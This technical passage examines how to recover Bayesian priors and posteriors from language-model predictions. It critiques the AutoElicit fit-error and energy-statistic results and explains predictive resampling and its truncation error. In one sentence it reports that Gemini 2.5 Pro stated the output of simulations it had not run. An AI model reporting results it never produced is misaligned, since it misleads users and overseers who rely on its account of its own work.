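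Capstick and colleagues write only that they generated the 25 inputs and asked the language model to predict the label or probability for them. They could have requested all 25 answers in one response, made 25 separate calls, or used a running conversation in which each answer stays in the prompt for the next question. The paper's example prompt and the documented use of their public Python package are both for eliciting priors directly. The code for the experiments is in a separate repository, llm-elicited-priors, and the prediction prompts there could show which method they used.

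Collecting all the answers in one response would not be sufficient to justify the shared-draw assumption. Four of the six AutoElicit datasets are classification tasks, in which the language model gives a probability for each patient. A Bayesian predictor that gives one patient a 0.7 probability of heart disease has not observed an outcome, so it gains no information about the coefficients, and its next answer is still an average over the whole posterior. A similar problem arises in a regression if the model responds to a request for a prediction with its best estimate. The assumption would be easier to defend if the prompt asked for simulated outcomes, such as a diagnosis for each patient, and each one stayed in the context while the model generated the next.

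A language model might depart from this Bayesian account by settling on particular coefficients early in a response, perhaps because of a prompt to act as a linear model. The shared-draw assumption would then be reasonable, but the spread would measure variation in those coefficients. Whether that variation matches a posterior would have to be tested separately.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) gives evidence that asking for values one at a time and asking for them all together produce different distributions. Its experiments used tasks in which a few observations leave a function underdetermined. With the same observations in the prompt, joint answers were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the observations. They also satisfied the task's constraints less often, a pattern that fits errors passing from earlier values to later ones. Warning the models that several functions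 were possible given the data broadened the answers they gave one at a time, by an amount that varied by model. The prompt had smaller effects on joint answers.

These results affect how to interpret a posterior recovered from joint answers, though they do not show what happened in AutoElicit. The 25 predictions may agree partly because the model copies the pattern of its first few answers. If those answers depart from the examples, the later ones may too, and the fitted line would still match all of them closely. A researcher could check for this by shuffling the inputs. A Bayesian simulator's fits would have the same distribution in every order, whereas copying would give too much influence to whichever inputs came first.

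### When the predictions are not linear

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a linear model is correct. If the predictions follow a curve, least squares still returns coefficients, but they describe the closest straight line over the chosen inputs, so different inputs give a different line.

Suppose a language model's predictions follow y = x + 0.1x³ exactly, with no uncertainty. For inputs spread uniformly between −c and c, the least-squares line has slope 1 + 0.06c².

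| Range of inputs | Fitted slope | Average squared fit error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.06 | 0.0002 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.24 | 0.015 |
| −5 to 5 | 2.50 | 3.6 |

The language model does not use a slope coefficient to make its predictions, so none of these slopes is the true one. A researcher would also report a good fit over the narrow range but a poor fit to the same predictions over the wide range.

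The curve also makes the fitted slopes vary for reasons unrelated to a posterior. Each fit uses a fresh set of 25 inputs, and a set with more values near −5 and 5 gives a steeper line. For inputs between −5 and 5, the slopes would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 across sets, even though the model always gives the same prediction for the same input. Reusing one set of inputs for every fit would remove this variation, but the slope would then depend on which set the researcher drew.

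Capstick and colleagues found a clear case of the wrong model class in their synthetic task. They put the equation y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ in the prompt and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to apply it to inputs between −5 and 5. The root mean squared error was 9.20. The correct answers have a standard deviation of about 7.07 around zero, so answering zero every time would have been more accurate. The model also tended not to predict negative values, which can distort a linear fit. If a language model applied the equation correctly but replaced every negative result with 0, the closest linear model would have coefficients of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, half the values in the equation, because the inputs are symmetric around zero.

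For the other tasks, Capstick and colleagues concluded from the fit errors that GPT-3.5-turbo used a linear model when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, they concluded this only for Heart Disease and Diabetes. Their project page suggests that the much longer prompt made GPT-3.5-turbo less consistent in following the instruction to predict linearly. The examples may also reveal a real nonlinear relationship in the data, which GPT-3.5-turbo then follows. Fit error alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In either case, the linear approximation may be least accurate for the posterior, which is the distribution the procedure is meant to recover.

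The range from −5 to 5 increases the risk. For the real datasets, Capstick and colleagues generally centred and scaled the variables, so most values should lie between −2 and 2. A uniform draw between −5 and 5 falls outside that range 60% of the time. With ten variables, only about one input in 10,000 has every value within the range, so nearly every question concerns a patient unlike those in the examples. The Heart Disease dataset also includes categorical variables, which the researchers left unscaled. If the uniform draws covered these too, as the description implies, the model had to make predictions for patients with a category coded as a number like 3.7.

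When the predictions are linear but noisy, a wide range of inputs does help estimate the slope more precisely. With one variable and a noise standard deviation of 1, noise alone gives the fitted slopes a standard deviation of about 0.07 for inputs between −5 and 5. Drawing the inputs from a standard normal distribution, which is closer to the scaled data, raises this to about 0.2. But for the curve above, the normal inputs would give a slope of 1.3 instead of 2.5, and 1.3 describes the predictions for typical patients much better. Fitting both sets of inputs would show how much the recovered coefficients depend on the choice of inputs.

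## Measuring the fit, and how it varied across tasks

For 25 predictions y₁ to y₂₅ and fitted values ŷ₁ to ŷ₂₅, the fit error is the average squared difference:

fit error = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / 25

The cubic predictor in the previous section had a fit error of 0.0002 over one range of inputs and 3.6 over another. A fit error is low or high only relative to a scale.

### Putting fit errors on a common scale

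A sensible scale is the amount by which the predictions vary from one input to the next. If they have a variance of 50, a fit error of 0.5 leaves 1% of the variation unexplained. If they have a variance of 1, the same fit error leaves half of it unexplained. Dividing one quantity by the other gives a version that researchers can compare across tasks:

normalised fit error = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

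Here ȳ is the mean of the predictions. A value of 0 means the simple model reproduces every prediction, and 1 means it does no better than a constant. Statisticians usually report one minus this quantity, called R².

With only 25 predictions, even the normalised error makes the fit look better than it is, because the coefficients adjust to chance patterns in the data. If the predictions were normally distributed random numbers unrelated to the inputs, a fit with k unknowns would still have an average normalised error of (25 − k)/24. This is 0.83 for a task with four input variables and an intercept, and 0.58 for one with ten variables and an intercept, so an error of 0.58 on the larger task would be no evidence of a linear pattern. Fitting the line to one set of predictions and measuring the error on predictions at fresh inputs avoids this problem.

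Classification needs more care because the fit error uses squared differences in logits, which magnify differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Predicting 0.98 instead of 0.99 adds about 300 times as much to the fit error as predicting 0.50 instead of 0.51.

Confidence alone can therefore raise the fit error. For example, a language model might divide patients by a straight boundary through the centre of the inputs, giving everyone on one side the same high probability and everyone on the other the same low probability. The table shows the error of the best linear fit to this model's logits over many inputs, assuming the weighted sum of variables that defines the boundary is roughly normally distributed.

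| Probabilities on the two sides | Fit error in squared logits | Normalised fit error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 7.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 17.3 | 0.36 |

The boundary and the proportion of variation that the line doesn't explain are the same in every row. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 make the raw figure arbitrary, because their logits are infinite and the researcher must choose nearby values to use instead. Replacing 1 with 0.999 gives a logit of 6.9, while replacing it with 0.999999 gives 13.8.

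### GPT-3.5-turbo's results by dataset

Capstick and colleagues plot their raw fit errors as histograms, leaving out the most extreme 2.5% of values at each end. The table lists the highest labelled value on each error axis, which shows roughly how far the errors extended but not their average.

| Dataset | Units | Without examples | With 25 examples | Capstick and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
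| Diabetes | squared target units | 2 | 4 | Low, then higher but still low |
| Heart Disease | squared logits | 20 | 30 | Low, then higher but still low |
| Hypothyroid | squared logits | 30 | 60 | Low, then large |
| Breast Cancer | squared logits | 20 | 40 | Low, then large |
| Urinary tract infection | squared logits | 15 | Not run | Low |
| Synthetic equation | squared target units | 30 | 40 | High throughout |

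The infection dataset comes from home monitoring of people with dementia. It is private, so the researchers could not put its records in a prompt.

The error ranges alone don't explain these readings. Errors count as low for Hypothyroid without examples and for Heart Disease with them, where the axis reaches 30, but as large for Breast Cancer, where it reaches 40. The bar heights support the readings better. They appear to show the share of fits in each bar. When the prompt includes examples, the highest label falls only from 0.5 to 0.25 for Heart Disease, but from 0.5 to 0.1 for Hypothyroid and from 0.2 to 0.05 for Breast Cancer. Many of the Heart Disease fits therefore seem to have had similar errors, presumably small ones, with a long tail of bad fits. The errors for the other two datasets are much more spread out.

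Diabetes has by far the smallest raw errors, but its predictions may have varied very little. Most of the recovered prior coefficients lie within about 0.2 of zero. Ten coefficients of size 0.1, with inputs drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, would give predictions a variance of only 0.83. A fit error of 0.5 added to this would make up 38% of the total variation.

Random answers could have produced similar results on the Diabetes task. If GPT-3.5-turbo's answers had varied randomly around a constant with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of the patient, the average fit error would have been 0.56, and about 95% of the fitted coefficients would have fallen within 0.19 of zero. Both figures are consistent with the Diabetes histograms. This doesn't show that the recovered Diabetes prior is noise, but a low raw fit error cannot rule that out. A normalised error well below 0.58 could rule it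 out.

For the synthetic task, the prompt states the correct equation, so the fit can be compared with it. GPT-3.5-turbo's root mean squared error of 9.20 corresponds to a mean squared error of 84.6, which combines the scatter of the predictions around the fitted line with the distance of that line from the equation. The fit errors reach about 30, or perhaps 36 after allowing for the four fitted unknowns, which leaves about 50 for the distance. A flat line at zero would also contribute 50. Unless a few extreme answers dominate the total, the fitted lines were typically at least as far from the stated equation as that flat line. Fit error measures only the scatter, so a low value would not have revealed that the model was using the wrong coefficients.

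### Why the fits worsened when the prompt contained examples

Capstick and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt made GPT-3.5-turbo worse at following the instruction to predict linearly. They expect the errors to shrink as models improve.

Prompt length is a poor explanation for the worse fit on Hypothyroid. That dataset has four variables, so 25 examples add 100 measurements to the prompt. Heart Disease and Diabetes each have ten variables and add 250 measurements, yet their fits were acceptable. The number of unknowns explains a little of the difference. For the same amount of random scatter, a fit with five unknowns has an average raw error 43% higher than a fit with 11, because a fit with fewer unknowns can match less of the scatter.

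Confidence fits the pattern better, because the two datasets with large errors are the ones where the classes are easiest to separate. In the main AutoElicit experiments, ordinary logistic models reached accuracies of around 0.9 on Hypothyroid and Breast Cancer, but only around 0.7 on Heart Disease. Clearly separated examples may have led GPT-3.5-turbo to answer with probabilities near 0 and 1, or to copy the 0s and 1s of the labels, and either would inflate an error measured in logits. If so, the raw errors exaggerate how much the fit worsened. Diabetes would not be affected, because it is a regression and its predictions need no conversion to logits. The normalised errors, or a histogram of the predicted probabilities, would help to test this explanation.

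The model may also have followed real curves in the examples, as suggested earlier. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from functions drawn from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how smooth those functions are. As points accumulated, the models' errors generally approached those of a regression that used the correct kernel. The models' errors stayed well below those expected from copying the nearest point.

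A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Adding irrelevant text to a prompt that has no examples would test the effect of length. Replacing the real labels with ones generated by a known logistic model would remove any real curvature without changing the length. Varying the size of that model's coefficients would then show how much of the fit error comes from confident answers.

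Another option is to fit a more flexible model and check whether it explains the predictions better, but the comparison can mislead. Akata and colleagues scored each kernel by the log-likelihood of the language model's predictions, and rough kernels scored higher than smooth ones. This is partly because rough kernels give wider predictive distributions, which penalise a miss less. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a log density of −9.5 to a prediction 0.10 from its centre. One with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives a higher log density, 0.3, to a prediction 0.15 from its centre.

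Akata and colleagues confirmed the problem by scoring predictions from a Gaussian process with a known smooth kernel, and the rough kernel still scored best. After they corrected for width, some of the language models' predictions became more likely under smoother kernels, although shorter length scales (functions that change over shorter distances) still scored better. Researchers could check a linear fit the same way, by scoring a simulated predictor that is linear by construction before drawing conclusions about a language model.

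### The energy statistic

Comparing two recovered distributions requires a measure of distance between them. Capstick and colleagues use the energy statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Let X and X′ be independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ independent draws from the other. Then:

energy statistic = (2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖) / (2E‖X − Y‖)

E denotes an average, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance over all the coefficients together. If the two distributions are the same, the average distance between one draw from each equals the average distance between two draws from either one, so the numerator is zero.

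Two distributions can differ considerably and still have a small score. Two normal distributions score about 0.04 if both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 0.4 apart, or if their means are equal and one is 55% as wide as the other. A difference confined to a few coefficients also has less effect on the score. With ten independent coefficients of equal width, the score would still be about 0.04 if nine matched perfectly and the tenth was off by 1.3 standard deviations.

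Capstick and colleagues first used the statistic to compare two sets of priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, those it gave when asked and those recovered from its predictions. The scores were 0.15 for Hypothyroid, 0.18 for Heart Disease, 0.31 for Breast Cancer, 0.38 for Diabetes, 0.39 for urinary tract infection and 0.45 for the synthetic task. They suspect the model has relevant knowledge but does not use it when predicting, since the recovered coefficients tend to centre on zero.

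Errors in the recovered width could account for some of these scores. The stated priors for Heart Disease and Hypothyroid were more spread out than the recovered ones, and a recovery procedure that underestimates spread would produce such a difference by itself. But differences in width cannot fully explain the scores above 0.29, because two normal distributions with the same mean never score higher than that, however much their widths differ.

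The stated and recovered priors may also describe different quantities. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, elicited priors over regression coefficients from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Much of the error came from the models' tendency to report each variable's effect on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes the effect with the other variables held fixed. If two measurements of a tumour rise together, each will appear strongly predictive alone, but their coefficients in a joint model may be much smaller. The AutoElicit recovery procedure draws each input independently, so its fitted coefficients describe effects with the other variables held fixed. If GPT-3.5-turbo had the same tendency, its stated priors would often be further from zero than the recovered ones, even if both reflected the same knowledge.

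### Comparing the recovered posterior with Bayes' rule

Capstick and colleagues also used the statistic in the previous section's test of updating, to compare each recovered posterior with the result of applying Bayes' rule to the recovered prior. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five sets of examples. For scale, the next two columns give the shift or narrowing between two normal distributions that would produce the same score.

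| Dataset | Energy statistic | Equivalent shift | Equivalent narrowing | Fit error with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.2 standard deviations | to 75% of the width | Large |
| Diabetes | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.3 standard deviations | to 66% | Low |
| Heart Disease | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.4 standard deviations | to 55% | Low |
| Hypothyroid | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.5 standard deviations | to 47% | Large |

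Capstick and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo approximated Bayesian inference for Diabetes but not for Heart Disease. For the sets of examples they plot, the scores were 0.015 and 0.032. They set aside the results for Breast Cancer and Hypothyroid because the fits were poor.

Breast Cancer has the best score of the four tasks, but the score compares the coefficients of a linear model that does not describe GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions well. Those coefficients depend on the inputs that the researchers happened to draw, so we learn little about how the language model responds to evidence when two sets of them agree.

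Poor fits can even improve the score, because the energy statistic measures differences relative to the spread of the distributions. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 and means 0.3 apart score 0.08. Adding fitting noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 to both lowers the score to 0.013, close to the Breast Cancer result. In the actual comparison, Bayes' rule would narrow the noisy prior somewhat, but 25 yes-or-no labels only loosely constrain the coefficients of many correlated variables. The more coefficients there are, the further off a single one can be at the same score. At a score of 0.01, one coefficient could be off by 1.1 standard deviations if there are 30, as the Breast Cancer dataset's description implies, or by 0.6 if there are ten, the number shown in its coefficient histograms.

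The Diabetes result has a different weakness, because a low score is informative only if a model that failed to update would have scored higher. If the recovered prior for one coefficient has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the examples alone indicate a value of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.4, Bayes' rule moves the mean only to 0.06. A language model that ignored the examples would keep the prior and score 0.026, which falls between the results for Diabetes and Heart Disease.

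The recovered Diabetes prior is narrow, so 25 examples may not have moved it far. The recovered posterior covers a similar range, roughly −0.25 to 0.25. Interpreting the Diabetes score of about 0.02 requires a missing baseline, the energy statistic between the recovered prior and the distribution that Bayes' rule produces from it. If that baseline were also about 0.02, we could not tell from the score whether the model updated on the examples or ignored them, but if it were 0.2, the score would be good evidence that the posterior moved as Bayes' rule requires from that prior.

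This kind of evidence requires a low fit error, because Bayes' rule for linear coefficients does not apply to predictions that are far from linear. But a low fit error does not show that the recovered widths are right, and an error in the prior's width can make a faulty update look correct. In the earlier example, the recovery procedure shrank the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.27, and correct updating led to a mean of 0.80. Suppose the language model instead responds too weakly to the examples and moves only to 0.22. Bayes' rule applied to the recovered prior also gives 0.22. If the recovered posterior were about as wide as the calculated one, the energy statistic would be close to zero and the model would pass, although it had moved only about a quarter as far as it should have. The fit error could be low whether the model updated correctly or too weakly.

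### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of this recovery procedure on language models released in 2025 or 2026. Zou and Liu audited the stated priors of recent models but did not fit a regression to the models' predictions from examples. The results by dataset therefore describe GPT-3.5-turbo, and the expectation that fit errors will fall as models improve has not been tested directly.

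Related evidence makes lower fit errors plausible. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an explicit prior over eight fictional classes of protein, the probabilities of each experimental result, and a series of results, then compared the models' stated posteriors with the exact ones. Models that had to answer immediately did badly. By the end of the series, they gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. When the same models could reason at length before answering, their posteriors were almost exact. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian reference.

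The models stated these posteriors after receiving all the inputs to Bayes' rule, so the results do not show what prior a model would use by itself. They suggest that a current model, told to predict with logistic regression, could carry out the regression explicitly and answer from the result, which would bring its fit error close to zero. But if it answered every question from a single best-fitting line, the recovered posterior would have almost no width.

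The way researchers collect the predictions may still affect the fit for newer models. Filbry and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of logically related events, such as a film's rating exceeding different thresholds. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking within one conversation reduced this to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Predictions collected in a single conversation may likewise lie closer to one line, which would lower the fit error without changing what the model had learned from the examples.

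## Sampling the posterior by having the model generate more data

The AutoElicit procedure recovers the right spread only if all the predictions in a fit share one draw of the coefficients. When a Bayesian model generates observations in sequence, keeping each one in the context, the observations share a draw, and a long enough sequence reveals its value.

Aswadi and colleagues call this method predictive Monte Carlo and trace it to a 2020 paper by Fortini and Petrone. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2023), in *Martingale Posterior Distributions*, call it predictive resampling. Their martingale posterior is the distribution of a parameter computed on each of many long rollouts that start from the same observed data. The parameter can be any summary of a complete dataset, such as a median or a regression coefficient, even if the predictive model has no such parameter. Aswadi and colleagues applied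 the method to Bayes-filtered transformers, which are trained on sequences made by drawing a task from a known prior and then drawing data from that task.

### The algorithm

For the coin with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Put the 32 observed flips in the context.
2. Read off the model's probability that the next flip is a one, and draw a flip with that probability.
3. Add the flip to the context and return to step 2, until there are N new flips.
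4. Compute the proportion of ones in the completed sequence and record it as one draw of the bias.
5. Go back to the original 32 flips and repeat steps 2 to 4, until there are R draws.

The R recorded proportions form the recovered posterior. Starting the rollouts from an empty context instead gives a recovered prior. For the coin, Aswadi and colleagues used 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips each.

For other kinds of data, step 4 uses a different summary. With balls of several colours, the summary is the proportion of each colour, and with a regression, it is the least-squares coefficients. With a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, it is the frequency of each transition.

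Step 2 requires a full predictive distribution. If a rollout added the mean prediction at every step, the added data would keep reinforcing the model's initial estimate, and the draws would have almost no spread. Earlier transformers for in-context regression gave only a single best prediction, so Aswadi and colleagues trained theirs to assign probabilities to 256 ranges of the response.

### Why the draws follow the posterior

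If the predictions are exactly Bayesian, the probability of any particular run of N new flips is:

p(next N flips | flips so far) = ∫ p(next N flips | θ) × p(θ | flips so far) dθ

A rollout builds up the left-hand side one flip at a time. The right-hand side describes drawing a bias from the posterior and tossing a coin with that bias N times. A given sequence has the same probability under both procedures. For example, the probability that a rollout from the 32 flips begins with two ones is 6/34 × 7/35, or 0.0353, which is also the average of θ² under Beta(6,28).

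In the second experiment, the proportion of ones approaches the drawn bias as N grows. The same must be true of the rollouts, so their long-run proportions of ones follow the Beta(6,28) distribution, even though the model never explicitly draws a bias.

The final proportions vary between rollouts because the model responds to its own flips. Each generated 1 makes further 1s more likely and each 0 makes them less likely, so chance results early in a rollout push it towards a high or low proportion of 1s, and later flips tend to keep it there. If the model ignored the generated flips and kept its initial prediction of 0.176, every long rollout would finish near 0.176. A trained network or language model is at best approximately Bayesian, and any systematic drift in its predictions during a rollout distorts the sampled posterior.

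### Truncation error

A rollout has to stop, and the proportion at that point differs from its long-run limit. For the coin, the size of this truncation error has an exact formula. Let c be the sum of the posterior's two parameters, which is 34 for Beta(6,28), and let m and v be the posterior's mean and variance, so that v = m(1−m)/(c+1).

For a given bias θ, the proportion of ones among N generated flips has mean θ and variance θ(1−θ)/N. The posterior average of θ(1−θ) is m(1−m) − v, which equals cv. Adding the variance of θ itself gives:

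variance of the generated proportion = v + cv/N = v × (1 + c/N)

The generated flips alone therefore give a standard deviation that is √(1 + 34/N) times the true one.

Aswadi and colleagues include the observed flips when they compute the proportion. Those 32 flips are identical in every rollout, so only N of the N + 32 flips vary, and the standard deviation shrinks accordingly:

recovered standard deviation / true standard deviation = N/(N + 32) × √(1 + 34/N)

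| Generated flips | Ratio with the 32 observed flips included | Ratio with generated flips only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.59 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 320 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 3,200 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

The proportion among the generated flips alone varies too much, because it still contains the randomness of a finite number of tosses. Including the observed flips makes the proportion vary too little, because it keeps every rollout close to the observed 5/32. After 16 generated flips, for instance, the overall proportion cannot be below 5/48, or 0.104, although 12% of the Beta(6,28) distribution lies below that value. The mean is also too low, at 0.163 instead of 0.176, whereas the generated flips alone have the correct mean at any length.

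The estimated posterior can be too wide even when the observed data are included. If the prior were equivalent to 100 flips instead of two, rollouts of 320 flips would give a standard deviation 8% too large, because the tossing noise would widen the estimate more than the fixed flips would narrow it.

With the 450-flip rollouts that Aswadi and colleagues used, the ratio is 0.97, so an exactly Bayesian model would appear to have a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of 0.064, a difference that would be hard to see in a histogram. For the recovered prior, c is only 2 and the error is about 0.2%. More informative prompts require longer rollouts. After 32 observed flips, an error below 1% requires about 1,500 generated flips if the researcher includes the observed ones and 1,700 otherwise. After 320 observed flips, roughly ten times as many are needed.

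A researcher who needs only the variance can avoid truncation error by splitting each rollout in half. If the model is exactly Bayesian, the two halves share a bias but have independent tossing noise, so the covariance between their proportions across rollouts equals the posterior variance at any rollout length. This extends the earlier two-flip formula. The estimate is noisier, however. With 1,000 rollouts of 16 flips, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 8%, compared with a fixed error of 41% when the researcher pools the generated and observed flips.

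The choice of summary in step 4 can add another error. In their Markov chain experiments, Aswadi and colleagues add one to every transition count so that rarely visited states still have usable probabilities. This moves the estimates towards equal probabilities. Their rollouts have 400 steps and ten states, so each state occurs about 40 times on average. After 40 visits, a transition with a true probability of 0.5 gets an average estimate of 21/50, or 0.42. Rollouts of 1,000 steps, still within the training length, would raise the average estimate to about 0.46. The recovered distributions matched the references less closely for Markov chains than for the other tasks. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the large number of parameters and the small network were responsible, but the added counts probably contributed too.

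### Monte Carlo error

Monte Carlo error comes from using a limited number of rollouts, so it falls as R increases, whereas truncation error depends on N. With a million rollouts of 16 flips, Monte Carlo error would be very small, but the estimated standard deviation would still be 41% too small.

For a roughly normal posterior, the standard deviation estimated from R rollouts has a relative error of about 1/√(2R), which is 7% for 100 rollouts and 2% for 1,000. The error in the mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √R, or 0.006 for the coin with 100 rollouts. The tails are harder to estimate because only two or three of 100 draws should fall in the top 2.5%.

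The method requires R × N predictions, so when the total is fixed, increasing R means reducing N. The table compares three ways to divide 32,000 predictions between R and N for the coin, with the observed flips included.

| Rollouts | Flips per rollout | Truncation error in the standard deviation | Typical Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | −28% | 2% |
| 100 | 320 | −4% | 7% |
| 10 | 3,200 | −0.5% | 22% |

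The middle row is close to the best choice. Aswadi and colleagues used 100 rollouts per prompt for coloured balls and regression, and 128 for Markov chains. They averaged the distance from a reference over 16 to 128 prompts, so the averages are more reliable than the posterior for any single prompt.

Repeating the analysis with a new random seed reveals Monte Carlo error but not truncation error, because every repetition stops the rollouts at the same length. To detect truncation error, a researcher can extend the rollouts and check whether the spread keeps changing.

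### Where the inputs come from in a regression

In a regression, the model predicts a response only after it receives an input, so each step of a rollout needs a new input. Aswadi and colleagues drew new inputs from the same normal distribution they had used to generate the training inputs. At each step, they added an input, sampled a response, and kept the pair in the context. They fitted least squares to all the observed and generated pairs.

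These fits also have a truncation error. The regression had eight coefficients and a noise variance of 0.25, and a rollout from an empty context had 56 pairs. With normally distributed inputs, noise alone gives each fitted coefficient a standard deviation of √(0.25/47), or 0.07. One of the networks was trained on only eight sets of coefficients. Even if its implied prior consisted of exactly those eight points, the recovered prior would have eight clusters of about that width.

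For real data, the distribution of inputs is usually unknown. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for TabPFN, a transformer trained on a wide range of synthetic datasets to make predictions from tables. TabPFN predicts labels but not inputs. Fong and colleagues suggest reusing the observed inputs with random weights, which Fortini and colleagues describe as an approximation at best.

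When there are few examples, reusing their inputs limits what a rollout can determine. In AutoElicit's Breast Cancer task, for example, a rollout that only repeated the 25 example inputs could not determine all 31 coefficients, no matter how long it was.

A language model could write the inputs itself, but they might then depend on the responses already in the context. Fortini and colleagues prove a result for regression that assumes new inputs do not depend on past responses once the past inputs are known. This assumption would fail if, for example, the model described sicker patients after a run of positive diagnoses.

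The choice of inputs matters most when the researcher's model is wrong. If the predictions are linear, the input distribution affects how quickly the coefficients converge but not the values they converge to. If the predictions follow a curve, as with the cubic predictor described earlier, the fitted slope depends on the range of inputs, however long the rollouts are.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks Using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) avoids generating inputs by using TabPFN only for the initial predictive distribution at one chosen input. A separate formula, which has the martingale property by construction, then updates that distribution during the rollout. Fortini and colleagues point out that the resulting uncertainty comes from the combination of TabPFN and the formula. The spread is therefore weak evidence of how TabPFN itself would respond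 to more data. In their tests with 1,000 examples, the method's 95% intervals contained the true probability every time for a linear process with normal noise, but only 7% of the time for count data.

### Rollouts longer than the training sequences

Rollouts must be long to keep truncation error small, but a network may behave differently on sequences longer than any it saw in training. Aswadi and colleagues stayed within the training length, so their results give no evidence about longer rollouts. Their coin sequences reached 482 flips, against 511 in training, and their sequences of coloured balls stopped at the training length of 255. Some networks cannot process longer sequences at all, because they learn a separate vector for each position and have none for positions beyond the training length.

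Fortini and colleagues trained two small transformers without positional encoding on sequences of 1,024 coin flips, with biases drawn from the flat prior. They then generated 16 rollouts of 10,001 flips from each network and compared the size of the updates after flip 2,000, well beyond the training length, with the size expected from Bayes' rule. The two agreed closely for the network trained for 50,000 steps. For the network trained for 600 steps, the squared updates added up to 0.3 to 0.5 of the expected total when the proportion of ones was near 0 or 1. A posterior recovered from updates of that size would be about 55% to 70% as wide as it should be.

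*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that extra length can alter a network's inference. It studies transformers that estimate many hidden rates at once. Each rate produces one observed count, and all the rates come from one unknown distribution. The transformers have no positional encoding and no causal mask, the restriction that stops a network from using later items in a sequence. In the paper's model of these transformers, the estimate for an observation depends only on that observation and the proportion of each value in the input. Repeating the whole dataset would therefore leave every estimate unchanged, whereas a Bayesian who treated the copies as new data would become more certain.

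From this, Cannella and colleagues proved that an ideal estimator for training length n, when applied to a longer input of length t, uses a fractional posterior:

fractional posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(n/t)

At ten times the training length, each observation counts a tenth as much, so the total weight of the evidence stays equal to that of n observations. To test this, they trained transformers on data from a few candidate distributions and compared the outputs with those of fractional posteriors with various exponents. The best-matching exponent was close to n/t for each combination of lengths they plotted. The networks' errors continued to fall somewhat beyond the training length and then levelled off, as the theory implies.

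The effect on a coin rollout can be calculated, if we assume that the same rule applies. Let f be the proportion of ones after t flips. With a flat prior, the prediction beyond the training length would be:

p(next flip is a one) = (1 + nf) / (2 + n)

Here the prior's influence stays fixed instead of fading as flips accumulate, as it would in ordinary updating. The prediction is therefore always slightly closer to 0.5 than the observed proportion, and every rollout drifts towards 0.5. The drift is negligible for a network trained on 512 flips, where extending a rollout to 5,120 flips would move a proportion of 0.18 by only about 0.003. For a network trained on 32 flips, extending a rollout to 320 flips would move the same proportion to about 0.22, which is more than half the posterior standard deviation in the running example.

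Language models normally use positional information and a causal mask, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. Their context windows hold far more than a few thousand flips, but very long lists of coin flips are presumably rare in their training text. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method transfers to language models. Until researchers have tested longer rollouts on a particular model, it is probably safer to stay within familiar lengths and accept a known truncation error.

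### The predictive central limit theorem

The model's updates while it reads the observed data also contain information about the posterior's width. Fortini and colleagues use them to estimate the width without any rollouts.

An exactly Bayesian model's prediction for the next flip converges to the bias θ as flips keep arriving. The difference between θ and the current prediction is the sum of all future updates. Since these updates are uncorrelated, the posterior variance is the sum of their expected squares. The k-th update is approximately (flip − prediction)/k, so k² times its square averages about θ(1−θ). Past updates provide an estimate of this average, and the sum of 1/k² over all future flips is about 1/n, where n is the number of flips seen so far.

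Let gₖ be the predicted probability of a one after k flips and Δₖ = gₖ − gₖ₋₁ the k-th update. The predictive central limit theorem gives the approximation:

θ | first n flips ≈ Normal(gₙ, Vₙ/n), where Vₙ = (1/n) × Σ k²Δₖ²

For the 32 flips, the true posterior standard deviation is 0.064. The formula gives 0.056 if the 5 ones come first and 0.061 if they come last. Averaging the variance over all possible orders gives a standard deviation of 0.058, about 11% too low, and the normal distribution doesn't capture the skew of Beta(6,28). The approximation improves with more data. With their better-trained coin network, Fortini and colleagues show a close match to the exact posterior after 200 flips.

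They also give an estimate that does not depend on the order of the data if the predictions don't. It replaces Vₙ with n² × E[Δₙ₊₁²], where E[Δₙ₊₁²] is the average squared size of the next update. For the coin, it gives a standard deviation of 0.062.

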